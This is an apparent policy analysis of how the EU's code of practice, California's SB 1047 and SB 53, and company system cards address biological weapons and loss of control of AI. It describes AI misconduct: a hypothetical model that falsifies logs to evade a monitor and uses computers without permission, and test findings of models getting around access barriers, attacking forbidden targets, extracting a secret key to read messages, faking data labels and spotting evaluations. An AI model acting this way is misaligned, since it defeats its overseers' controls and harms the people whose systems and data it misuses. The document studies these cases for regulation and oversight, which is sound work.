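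Companies can avoid outside evaluation if they show that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if they search early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. After a failed search, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. Biosecurity specialists have worked with AI companies since at least 2023, whereas tests of propensity are newer, so a company could more plausibly report that it found no qualified evaluators for loss of control. Evaluators should also get free access to the model after release, and the company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

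In the third step, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of danger that it must define by what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. A company may also include propensities in a tier. It can use other criteria for risks that it identifies itself, but the four named risks need tiers of this type. A weapons tier can therefore use the usual measure of uplift, and a tier for loss of control might refer to automated AI research, as in Karnofsky's list of tripwires.

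If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not continue development, sale or use until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. This amounts to an if-then commitment triggered by capability. The second draft used the phrase "if-then", with capability X leading to mitigation Y. The weakness is that the companies choose the tiers. They must justify them to the AI Office and leave a safety margin, but two companies could still draw the line for dangerous autonomy in very different places.

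Mitigation is the fourth step. Most of the code's example safety measures come from work on misuse: filtering what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted customers. A few address risks from the model's own behaviour, such as removing training data that could lead a model to give a false account of its reasoning, or building defences against a model that subverts other safeguards. A company can choose different measures if they are appropriate and robust.

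The security provisions are more definite. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems, such as a model stealing its own weights. Companies must reduce this risk by running models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach, and by checking training data for signs of tampering. The second draft's section on insiders had covered only background checks and staff training, so the drafters added the duty to secure a company against its own model between December 2024 and July 2025. Measures against theft by outsiders would also help against biological misuse, and this duty may be the code's best example of extending such a measure to loss of control.

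The last step is a report, which the company writes before it sells the model. It explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. It must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which matters much more for loss of control than for weapons. The AI Office receives the full version, normally by the time the model goes on sale, and the public gets at most a summary.

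Officials need expertise to use such reports. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter praised the office's staff but called for many more, so that its AI safety unit would have 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A report on a model's propensities probably takes more expertise to interpret than a set of biology scores, because a good result may only mean that the model recognised the test.

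### Where the rules fit weapons better

The code is weakest on developers' internal use of their models. The second draft would have required signatories to assess a model before deploying it "internally or externally". The third draft emphasised the period before a model goes on the market, and the final text requires the full five-step process by then at the latest. That timing suits weapons misuse, but a model with access to the developer's systems could get out of control months earlier.

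The final text partly covers that period. Companies must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose, and a bad result can lead to a deeper assessment. They must also stop the model's use if the risk is unacceptable, and "use" includes use by the company itself. But the lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for rigour or outside evaluation. A developer could therefore let an unreleased model do much of the company's research based on tests that would not be enough to justify selling the model.

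The exemptions also suit weapons risks better than misalignment. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other things, it scores no higher on light benchmarks for the risk in question. Any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model will not help a novice much with biological weapons, but weak evidence that it is not misaligned, since a less capable model can be more inclined to disobey. The code rules out the exemption if the company knows of a difference in propensities that would raise the risk, but a company that has run only light tests may not know of one.

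The security duties, including sandboxing, do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a terrorist who can download a better model has no reason to steal a worse one. It makes less sense for a model that might escape, because the weaker model may behave badly even if the downloadable one behaves well. The duty to adopt appropriate safety measures still applies and could cover part of that risk.

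### Reporting serious incidents

The code's deadlines for a first report depend on the harm, and start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
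| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must describe the chain of events, the victims and its response, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed. Filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do so.

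The code's reporting rules fit loss of control better than biological misuse. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the company must report it to the AI Office even if nobody is hurt. If a chatbot gives a terrorist useful advice, the company has no such duty until someone falls ill or dies, or some other listed harm occurs. Even then, the company might not learn of its model's part for months, because investigators would first have to trace the outbreak to a person and then find that person's conversations. An escaped model, by contrast, should leave traces in the company's own records.

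The five-day category goes beyond the AI Act, which defines serious incidents by their results: death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Act, a cybersecurity breach counts only if it leads to one of these results. A company that has not signed the code could therefore argue that it need not report an escape that did no further damage.

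Some important events fall outside the code's incident categories, even for signatories. A model might deceive its evaluators, sabotage a safety experiment or ignore an instruction to stop, without a serious breach or any of the listed harms. The code calls an event a "near miss" if it could have led to an incident but did not. Near misses can oblige a company to review its safety policy or update its report on the model, so the AI Office may eventually read about them, but they have no reporting deadline of their own. The same is true of failed biological attacks. Most warnings of loss of control or biological misuse would probably be near misses, so regulators are likely to learn of them late.

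### Did biology bring loss of control into the code?

The order of events is strong evidence that the drafters did not start with weapons and work outwards to loss of control. Recital 110 covered control, alignment and self-replication before the drafting began, and the first draft included loss of control. The drafters later shortened the list, removing discrimination but keeping loss of control, whereas working outwards from weapons should have made it longer.

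The European Commission's second draft explains how the drafters chose the risks. They began with the Act's definition, then considered whether harm could happen quickly, cascade, be irreversible, or be caused by a few people. They also applied three practical criteria: major international frameworks had to recognise the risk, model providers had to be able to assess it, and existing work had to show that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. The drafters did not justify loss of control as an extension of CBRN risk or suggest that a method developed for one would work for the other.

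The international frameworks the drafters cited included the interim version of a scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Bengio had chaired that report, and he later chaired the working group on technical mitigations. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he had given misaligned systems equal weight with malicious users. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, was the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had covered both weapons and evasion of human control. People with these views hardly needed concerns about biological misuse to persuade them that the code should cover loss of control.

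It is less clear what respondents contributed. The opening statement of the European Commission's third draft lists 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, but does not break them down by risk. The drafters said this feedback led to substantial changes. When the chairs and vice-chairs published the final text, they cited "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not explain the choice of the four risks. Companies or campaigners may therefore have influenced the wording or the removal of discrimination from the list of risks. Loss of control was already in the first draft, so comments on the drafts cannot explain its inclusion, though the initial consultation could have encouraged the drafters to include it.

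Biology may still have influenced the form of the duties. Capability tiers, uplift studies and tests against determined users resemble the policies that companies had developed largely with weapons in mind, and Williams and Freund describe such policies as a foundation for the EU's rules. The requirement that existing work show a risk could be assessed also favoured dangers that companies had already done some testing on, though they had worked on hacking and autonomy as well as biology.

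Most likely, loss of control entered the code independently of CBRN, through Bletchley and Recital 110, and earlier work on weapons helped determine how companies would have to test for it. Including CBRN may also have made the whole chapter easier to defend. Governments that doubted loss of control might have accepted a list that began with weapons of mass destruction but resisted one that contained only misaligned models and manipulation. Neither the drafts nor the chairs' statement contains evidence of such a bargain.

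### Too narrow, or too speculative?

Critics who consider the list too narrow object mainly to what the drafters removed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that a later draft considerably weakened the first draft's safeguards and covered a narrower range of risks. It compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards once rather than certifying every car that contains the engine. By this reasoning, a model that discriminates will pass the fault on to thousands of products, so the model's developer should be the one to fix it.

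The final text includes non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes among the examples that a company must consider when it looks for further systemic risks. But the company decides for itself whether these are systemic risks, whereas it must always assess the four named risks. The drafters had a legal reason for caution, since the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, and much older and weaker systems can also discriminate. That argument is weaker for new forms of discrimination that only very capable models could cause.

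The opposite criticism is that loss of control is too speculative to rank with weapons and cyberattacks. When the drafters wrote the code, there was no known case of people permanently losing control of an advanced model, and researchers disagreed about whether one was likely. Companies would have to spend money estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, and officials would struggle to tell good estimates from bad ones. Apollo Research takes the danger seriously, but its *All Governances Papers* supports part of this criticism, warning that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice.

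Samwald and colleagues relied on the precautionary principle, an established rule of EU policy that allows action before the science is complete, and expected companies to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. This approach is reasonable for a danger that might be irreversible, though it could justify almost any addition to the list. The evidence is also uncertain in biology, where the 2025 laboratory trial was inconclusive and companies adopted safeguards anyway.

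A narrower loss-of-control item, limited to models that copy themselves or resist shutdown, might have been easier to test and enforce, but it would have missed a model that quietly sabotages research without leaving its developer's servers. Removing the item would have changed less than its critics might hope, because Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks whether or not the code names them, and Recital 110 would still have mentioned control.

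## California law: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California also covered weapons and loss of control in one law, on its second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, got SB 1047 through the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both bills covered both dangers, so comparing them gives a fairly good idea of why the first failed.

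### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in computing power to train, and to some costly modifications of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached the governor, listed four "critical harms" that a model might cause or materially enable:

1. the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
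2. cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them;
3. mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
4. other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

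The clause on autonomous crime came closest to covering loss of control. It did not depend on who chose the goal, so it would have covered a model that stole on its owner's orders as well as one that stole on its own initiative. A model that escaped its developer's control without killing anyone or doing great damage would not have caused a critical harm.

The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against well-resourced attackers and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol that explained when it would carry out a full shutdown. Before using the model for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk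 remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to work inside the company.

SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor, with access to unredacted documents, to check developers' compliance every year from 2026. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one expert in CBRN weapons and one in AI safety. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

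### The objection that the risks were hypothetical

Supporters of SB 1047 gave its critics arguments to use against it. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that the bill targeted models "not yet known to exist". They estimated that its threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the day, and thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The analysis began with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees warning that loss of control of AI might end in human extinction, and the staff called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger.

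Critics answered that there was too little evidence to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. The objection about evidence applied to biological weapons as well as to loss of control, since the RAND and OpenAI studies of that January had been inconclusive. The committee's staff quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but legislators cannot use it to decide how heavy the duties should be.

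Despite the objection, the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 15 (CalMatters, 2024). Newsom was more receptive to the objection. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. He also complained that its strict standards would apply to even the most basic uses of a large system, and that it was not based on "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

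Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought California had a part in regulating threats to national security. His point about smaller models applies particularly to biological design tools. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for these tools, but SB 1047 did not.

### The California report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. The group's findings, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), were published on 17 June 2025. The report based its account of the risks on the international scientific report that Bengio had chaired. It listed scams, bias and privacy violations as risks with clear evidence of harm, and hacking, biological attacks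 and loss of control as risks for which the evidence was "unclear but growing".

In the final version of their report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence for both CBRN risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft. For weapons, they cited companies' test results. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. For loss of control, they cited models that deceived their trainers, exploited loopholes in their objectives, and could often detect evaluations. They called these effects "currently benign" but thought they might foreshadow harm.

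The biological results were more striking, but they came from written tests, which are very different from laboratory work, and the trial with 153 novices later proved inconclusive. The report may therefore have made the biological evidence look stronger than it was, though no stronger than many specialists believed it to be at the time.

Bommasani and colleagues also addressed the objection that had helped to defeat SB 1047. They argued that evidence should include simulations, scientific reasoning and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. But they advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that models add to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. They favoured public disclosure, outside evaluation,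 whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system, but did not endorse any bill.

### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

All of the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on one term, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

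1. gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 lists loss of control alongside weapons, which SB 1047 did not. The clause applies only when the model's conduct could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or enormous losses, so a model that evades its developer's control but does no more than waste a week of computing time poses no catastrophic risk under the law. The EU's code of practice is broader because it treats loss of control as a risk in itself.

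The weapons clause excludes information from a model if people can find it in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. This exception does little for a developer whose model has evaded its control, because the danger then comes from the model's own actions.

### The duties

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that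 a model circumvents oversight.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries sent to Cal OES are confidential. They are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

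The duty to send summaries matters more for loss of control than for weapons, because a misaligned model can do damage before its release. The EU's code allows fairly light tests before release, while California at least requires companies to send regular updates to an authority. But companies only have to summarize whatever assessments they have made, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

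The same is true of most of the law. A company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but it could apparently describe one that involves very little. Breaking a promise made in its framework, though, can cost the company up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they don't.

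SB 53 gave responsibility to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes than software. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor debate, estimated that Cal OES might need a few million dollars a year for the work. The law does not reserve posts for specialists in weapons or AI safety, whereas SB 1047 would have reserved seats for them on its board. Cal OES could therefore receive a summary about a deceptive model and have no one able to judge it.

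### What developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Wiener's drafters had written broader versions in the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) set out those versions for a hearing on 16 July. The table compares them with the enacted law and the nearest provisions of SB 1047. Under SB 1047, an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

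| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or other unauthorised access | Reportable | Reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | Unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | If it caused death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
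| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No separate item | Unless it happened in a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The changes of 5 September 2025 removed most of the early warnings. If a foreign government stole a model's weights for weapons research, the theft would probably not kill anyone right away, so a report required only after a death could come months too late to stop the thief. Likewise, if a model copied itself to an outside server and stayed there, neither the clause on weight theft nor the one on loss of control would require a report until someone was hurt. Under the EU's code, the developer would have five days to report the same event.

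Deception is the only kind of incident that the law covers without requiring harm. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer or a stranger, in a way that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count, which is sensible because companies run many of these tests and might run fewer if they had to report every instance of deception. The manner of the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk has not increased.

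According to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Among other things, they dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July text would have required developers to publish assessments of risk from internal use, but the changes replaced these with confidential summaries. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that OpenAI and business groups opposed the bill. It also cited Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

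One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50. Another narrowed it. The July version's list of dangerous capabilities included helping a person carry out a cyberattack, but the signed law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. Expert help to human attackers remains a separate item only for CBRN weapons, which suggests that covering weapons misuse had firmer support than covering other kinds of misuse.

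### Two invented cases

Suppose a man with some training in biology gets past a chatbot's filters. Over several weeks he receives expert guidance on producing a dangerous pathogen, including advice he could not have found elsewhere. Before anyone is hurt, the developer discovers the conversations, closes his account and tells the police, who find equipment in his garage but no pathogen.

None of the four incident clauses clearly applies. No one accessed or altered the model's weights, and the developer did not lose control of the model. The man used deception to get past the filters, but the deception clause covers only a model that deceives its developer. The most relevant clause requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and so far no harm has occurred. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.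 On a literal reading, SB 53 does not require the developer to report, even though it has found what the weapons clause is meant to prevent.

The legislative record supports the opposite reading. The committee's September analysis gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident that the developer must immediately report to law enforcement. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, also lists "model-enabled CBRN threats" among the reportable incidents. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally. A careful company would probably report the case, but one that preferred not to could cite the word "harm" and the September amendments, which limited several categories to events that cause harm.

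In the second case, a developer uses an unreleased model to improve its own software, while another program checks the model's commands. The model learns which commands lead to interruptions. It begins to write false entries in its activity log so that it can finish its work without them, and it uses computers without permission. An engineer notices three weeks later. The model's weights have not left the company, and again nobody has been hurt.

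The clauses on weight theft and loss of control do not apply, since both require death or bodily injury. The deception clause might apply, because the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring and did so during real work. That depends on whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could argue that the model did this only to finish a harmless task. An official could answer that a model able to falsify its records for three weeks could hide something much worse. If the official is right, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it.

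Even if the company decides that the episode does not qualify, it may include some account of it in its next summary of risks from internal use to Cal OES. The company might report only that oversight of internal models needs improvement, but that would give the state a reason to ask questions. SB 53 provides no similar regular way for the state to learn of near misses in which a customer seeks help with a weapon.

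A misaligned model is therefore more likely to be reported to the authorities than a would-be terrorist is. This result would be odd if the law had started with biological misuse and treated loss of control as an addition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign the New York bill, and found that they define risks and incidents similarly and both require a safety framework. The version New York's legislature passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 did, and extended whistleblower protection to contractors. It also set much higher fines than California's, up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat. Unlike SB 53, it did not require a report with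 each released model. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois legislators were considering a similar bill in 2025. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Illinois and New York proposals would require developers to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual outside audits. SB 53 does not require such audits, which could cover misalignment as easily as weapons.

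### Did concern about weapons bring loss of control into the law?

The record does not show that legislators started with a weapons bill and later widened it, although the findings in an early print of SB 1047 give that idea some support. The findings, which explain why the legislature is acting, warn of AI that is not "properly subject to human controls" but name only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons as examples of the threats that could follow. Legislators kept this wording to the end, but the operative clauses were broader. By June 2024 they covered crimes by autonomous models, unrequested autonomous behaviour and the escape of model weights. One of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

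SB 53's findings list "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", in almost the same words and the same order as Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the international report. The drafters of the EU's code had relied on the interim version of that report. Bengio and Anderljung, who helped write the code, also reviewed the draft of the California report. SB 53 and the EU's code therefore share sources that treated misuse and loss of control together.

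The duty to assess internal use has a similar origin. The committee traced it to a passage in which Bommasani and colleagues warned that capable systems might deceive people and circumvent safety mechanisms. They argued, without reference to biology, that oversight should therefore extend to internal testing.

It is harder to tell whether the emphasis on weapons helped the bills to pass. Press coverage sometimes focused on misuse. CalMatters' report on the final SB 1047 votes mentioned cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure and CBRN weapons in its summary of the testing duty, but left out autonomous crime. Although committee members had read about human extinction, people who relied on such reports would have thought the bill was mainly about misuse.

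The clearest example of using weapons to explain misalignment comes from Wiener's office. Its press release illustrated the purpose of the deception clause with a model that lies to its developer, during routine testing, about how well its controls against bioweapon requests are working. The example turns an abstract worry about deception into something a politician can grasp immediately. But the office published the release a week after the legislature passed the bill, so it cannot have influenced the legislature's votes, though it may have helped to persuade Newsom, who had yet to decide whether to sign.

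Legislators never voted on a version of SB 53 limited to weapons, so the votes do not show how much each of the two dangers mattered to them. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before the July and September versions existed. In July its official subject line still described it as a measure on public computing, foundation models and whistleblowers, so senators probably voted for something much milder than the final law. In September the Assembly committee approved the amended bill 12 to 1. Wiener's office called the bill's passage bipartisan.

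The list of supporters gives little sign that biosecurity was important to the coalition. It includes labour unions, parents' groups, privacy campaigners, Anthropic, and organisations that work on AI alignment, such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but no group devoted mainly to biosecurity. The business associations that wanted further amendments complained in their joint letter about the revenue threshold, trade secrets, deadlines and fines, but did not ask legislators to remove loss of control from the bill.

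Biology may have helped more by supplying evidence. Newsom had demanded an empirical basis for any new law, and the working group's most concrete findings concerned biological capability. These findings probably made it easier to justify a law on catastrophic risk, including risks for which the measurements were weaker. If so, the work on biological misuse helped win acceptance for the clause on loss of control, though that clause had other origins.

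The difference between the two bills suggests that the choice of which dangers to address was not the main obstacle to passing a law. SB 53 names loss of control more plainly than SB 1047 did, yet Newsom signed it. SB 53 dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown capability, the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, and the heavy fines. Anthropic's letter of support said the bill was welcome partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. That fits Karnofsky's later point about what regulation can most easily require.

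## Company filings: how misalignment is assessed beside biological risk

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise what frontier companies already did. The companies' documents show how far that was true for misalignment. Besides their safety frameworks, developers publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for particular models. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting at length on misalignment alongside biological risk. But OpenAI rated its newest model against defined levels of biological capability and did not do the same for misalignment.

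A comparison can cover only what the companies publish. The AI Office and Cal OES also receive material that the public does not see.

### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three in the summer of 2025. xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported the next day, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that Meta had declined to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. It listed xAI separately and did not list Meta. Many of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

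Signing the code is weak evidence that a company agrees with it. Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI's choice is more informative, because the company accepted the safety chapter, which covers weapons and loss of control, and rejected the other two. Meta rejected the whole code, so this does not show what it thought of the safety chapter.

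All five companies already had a safety framework of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the following versions with the code:

| Company | EU code | Framework in November 2025 | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
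| Meta | Not signed | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full, by Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

Every version in the table predates 29 September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, so the California law cannot have been any of these companies' original reason for writing a framework. OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions also predate the final text of the EU code. The xAI framework came three weeks after the company promised to sign the code's safety chapter, and the two may be connected.

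OpenAI and Anthropic make a useful pair for a closer comparison. Both signed the whole code, and they report on misalignment in different ways.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

Under its framework, OpenAI rates models in several categories of dangerous capability, and a rating of "High" or "Critical" calls for stronger safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) rates the model Critical for hacking, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

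A High rating in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI gave the model four written tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with those of human experts. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound for its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
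|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative. It called the High rating a precaution and said further laboratory trials might change it. The same reasoning led both companies to adopt safeguards in 2025.

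A model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the whole job without people. OpenAI set four prediction tasks, such as forecasting how a change to a protein affects its function, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. OpenAI admitted that it had trouble setting several of these thresholds, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds are public, so critics can dispute them.

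To assess misalignment, OpenAI mainly compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Another test put the models in a very difficult hacking exercise with a planted target that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

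OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real programming tasks from its own staff, letting each model continue from the same point with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. At Astra's rate of 0.063 percent, a million tasks would produce about 630 flagged runs.

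OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter document published the same day, summarises these results by calling Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is probably true of the behaviour OpenAI tested. But improving on the previous model does not show that the new one is safe enough, especially when the previous generation included agents that broke into another company's systems. For biology, OpenAI compared Astra with human experts and attached a consequence to the result, but it published no rate of disobedience above which it would have withheld the model.

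OpenAI came closest to setting a limit when it discussed monitoring. Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's. OpenAI promised not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not say what the limit was.

### What outsiders found

SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities, including in a version trained not to refuse. On the virology test, Astra correctly answered 57.8 percent of the questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen. But on another test of knowledge about human pathogens, it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results broadly agree with OpenAI's own.

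The outside tests of misalignment were less reassuring than OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting that it was in a simulation. In a separate set of scenarios, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

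Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, and in about half at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Three days is too short to test a model whose reasoning so often mentions being evaluated, but it does not prove a breach of the EU code, because the code's 20 business days are only a guide and other testers also took part.

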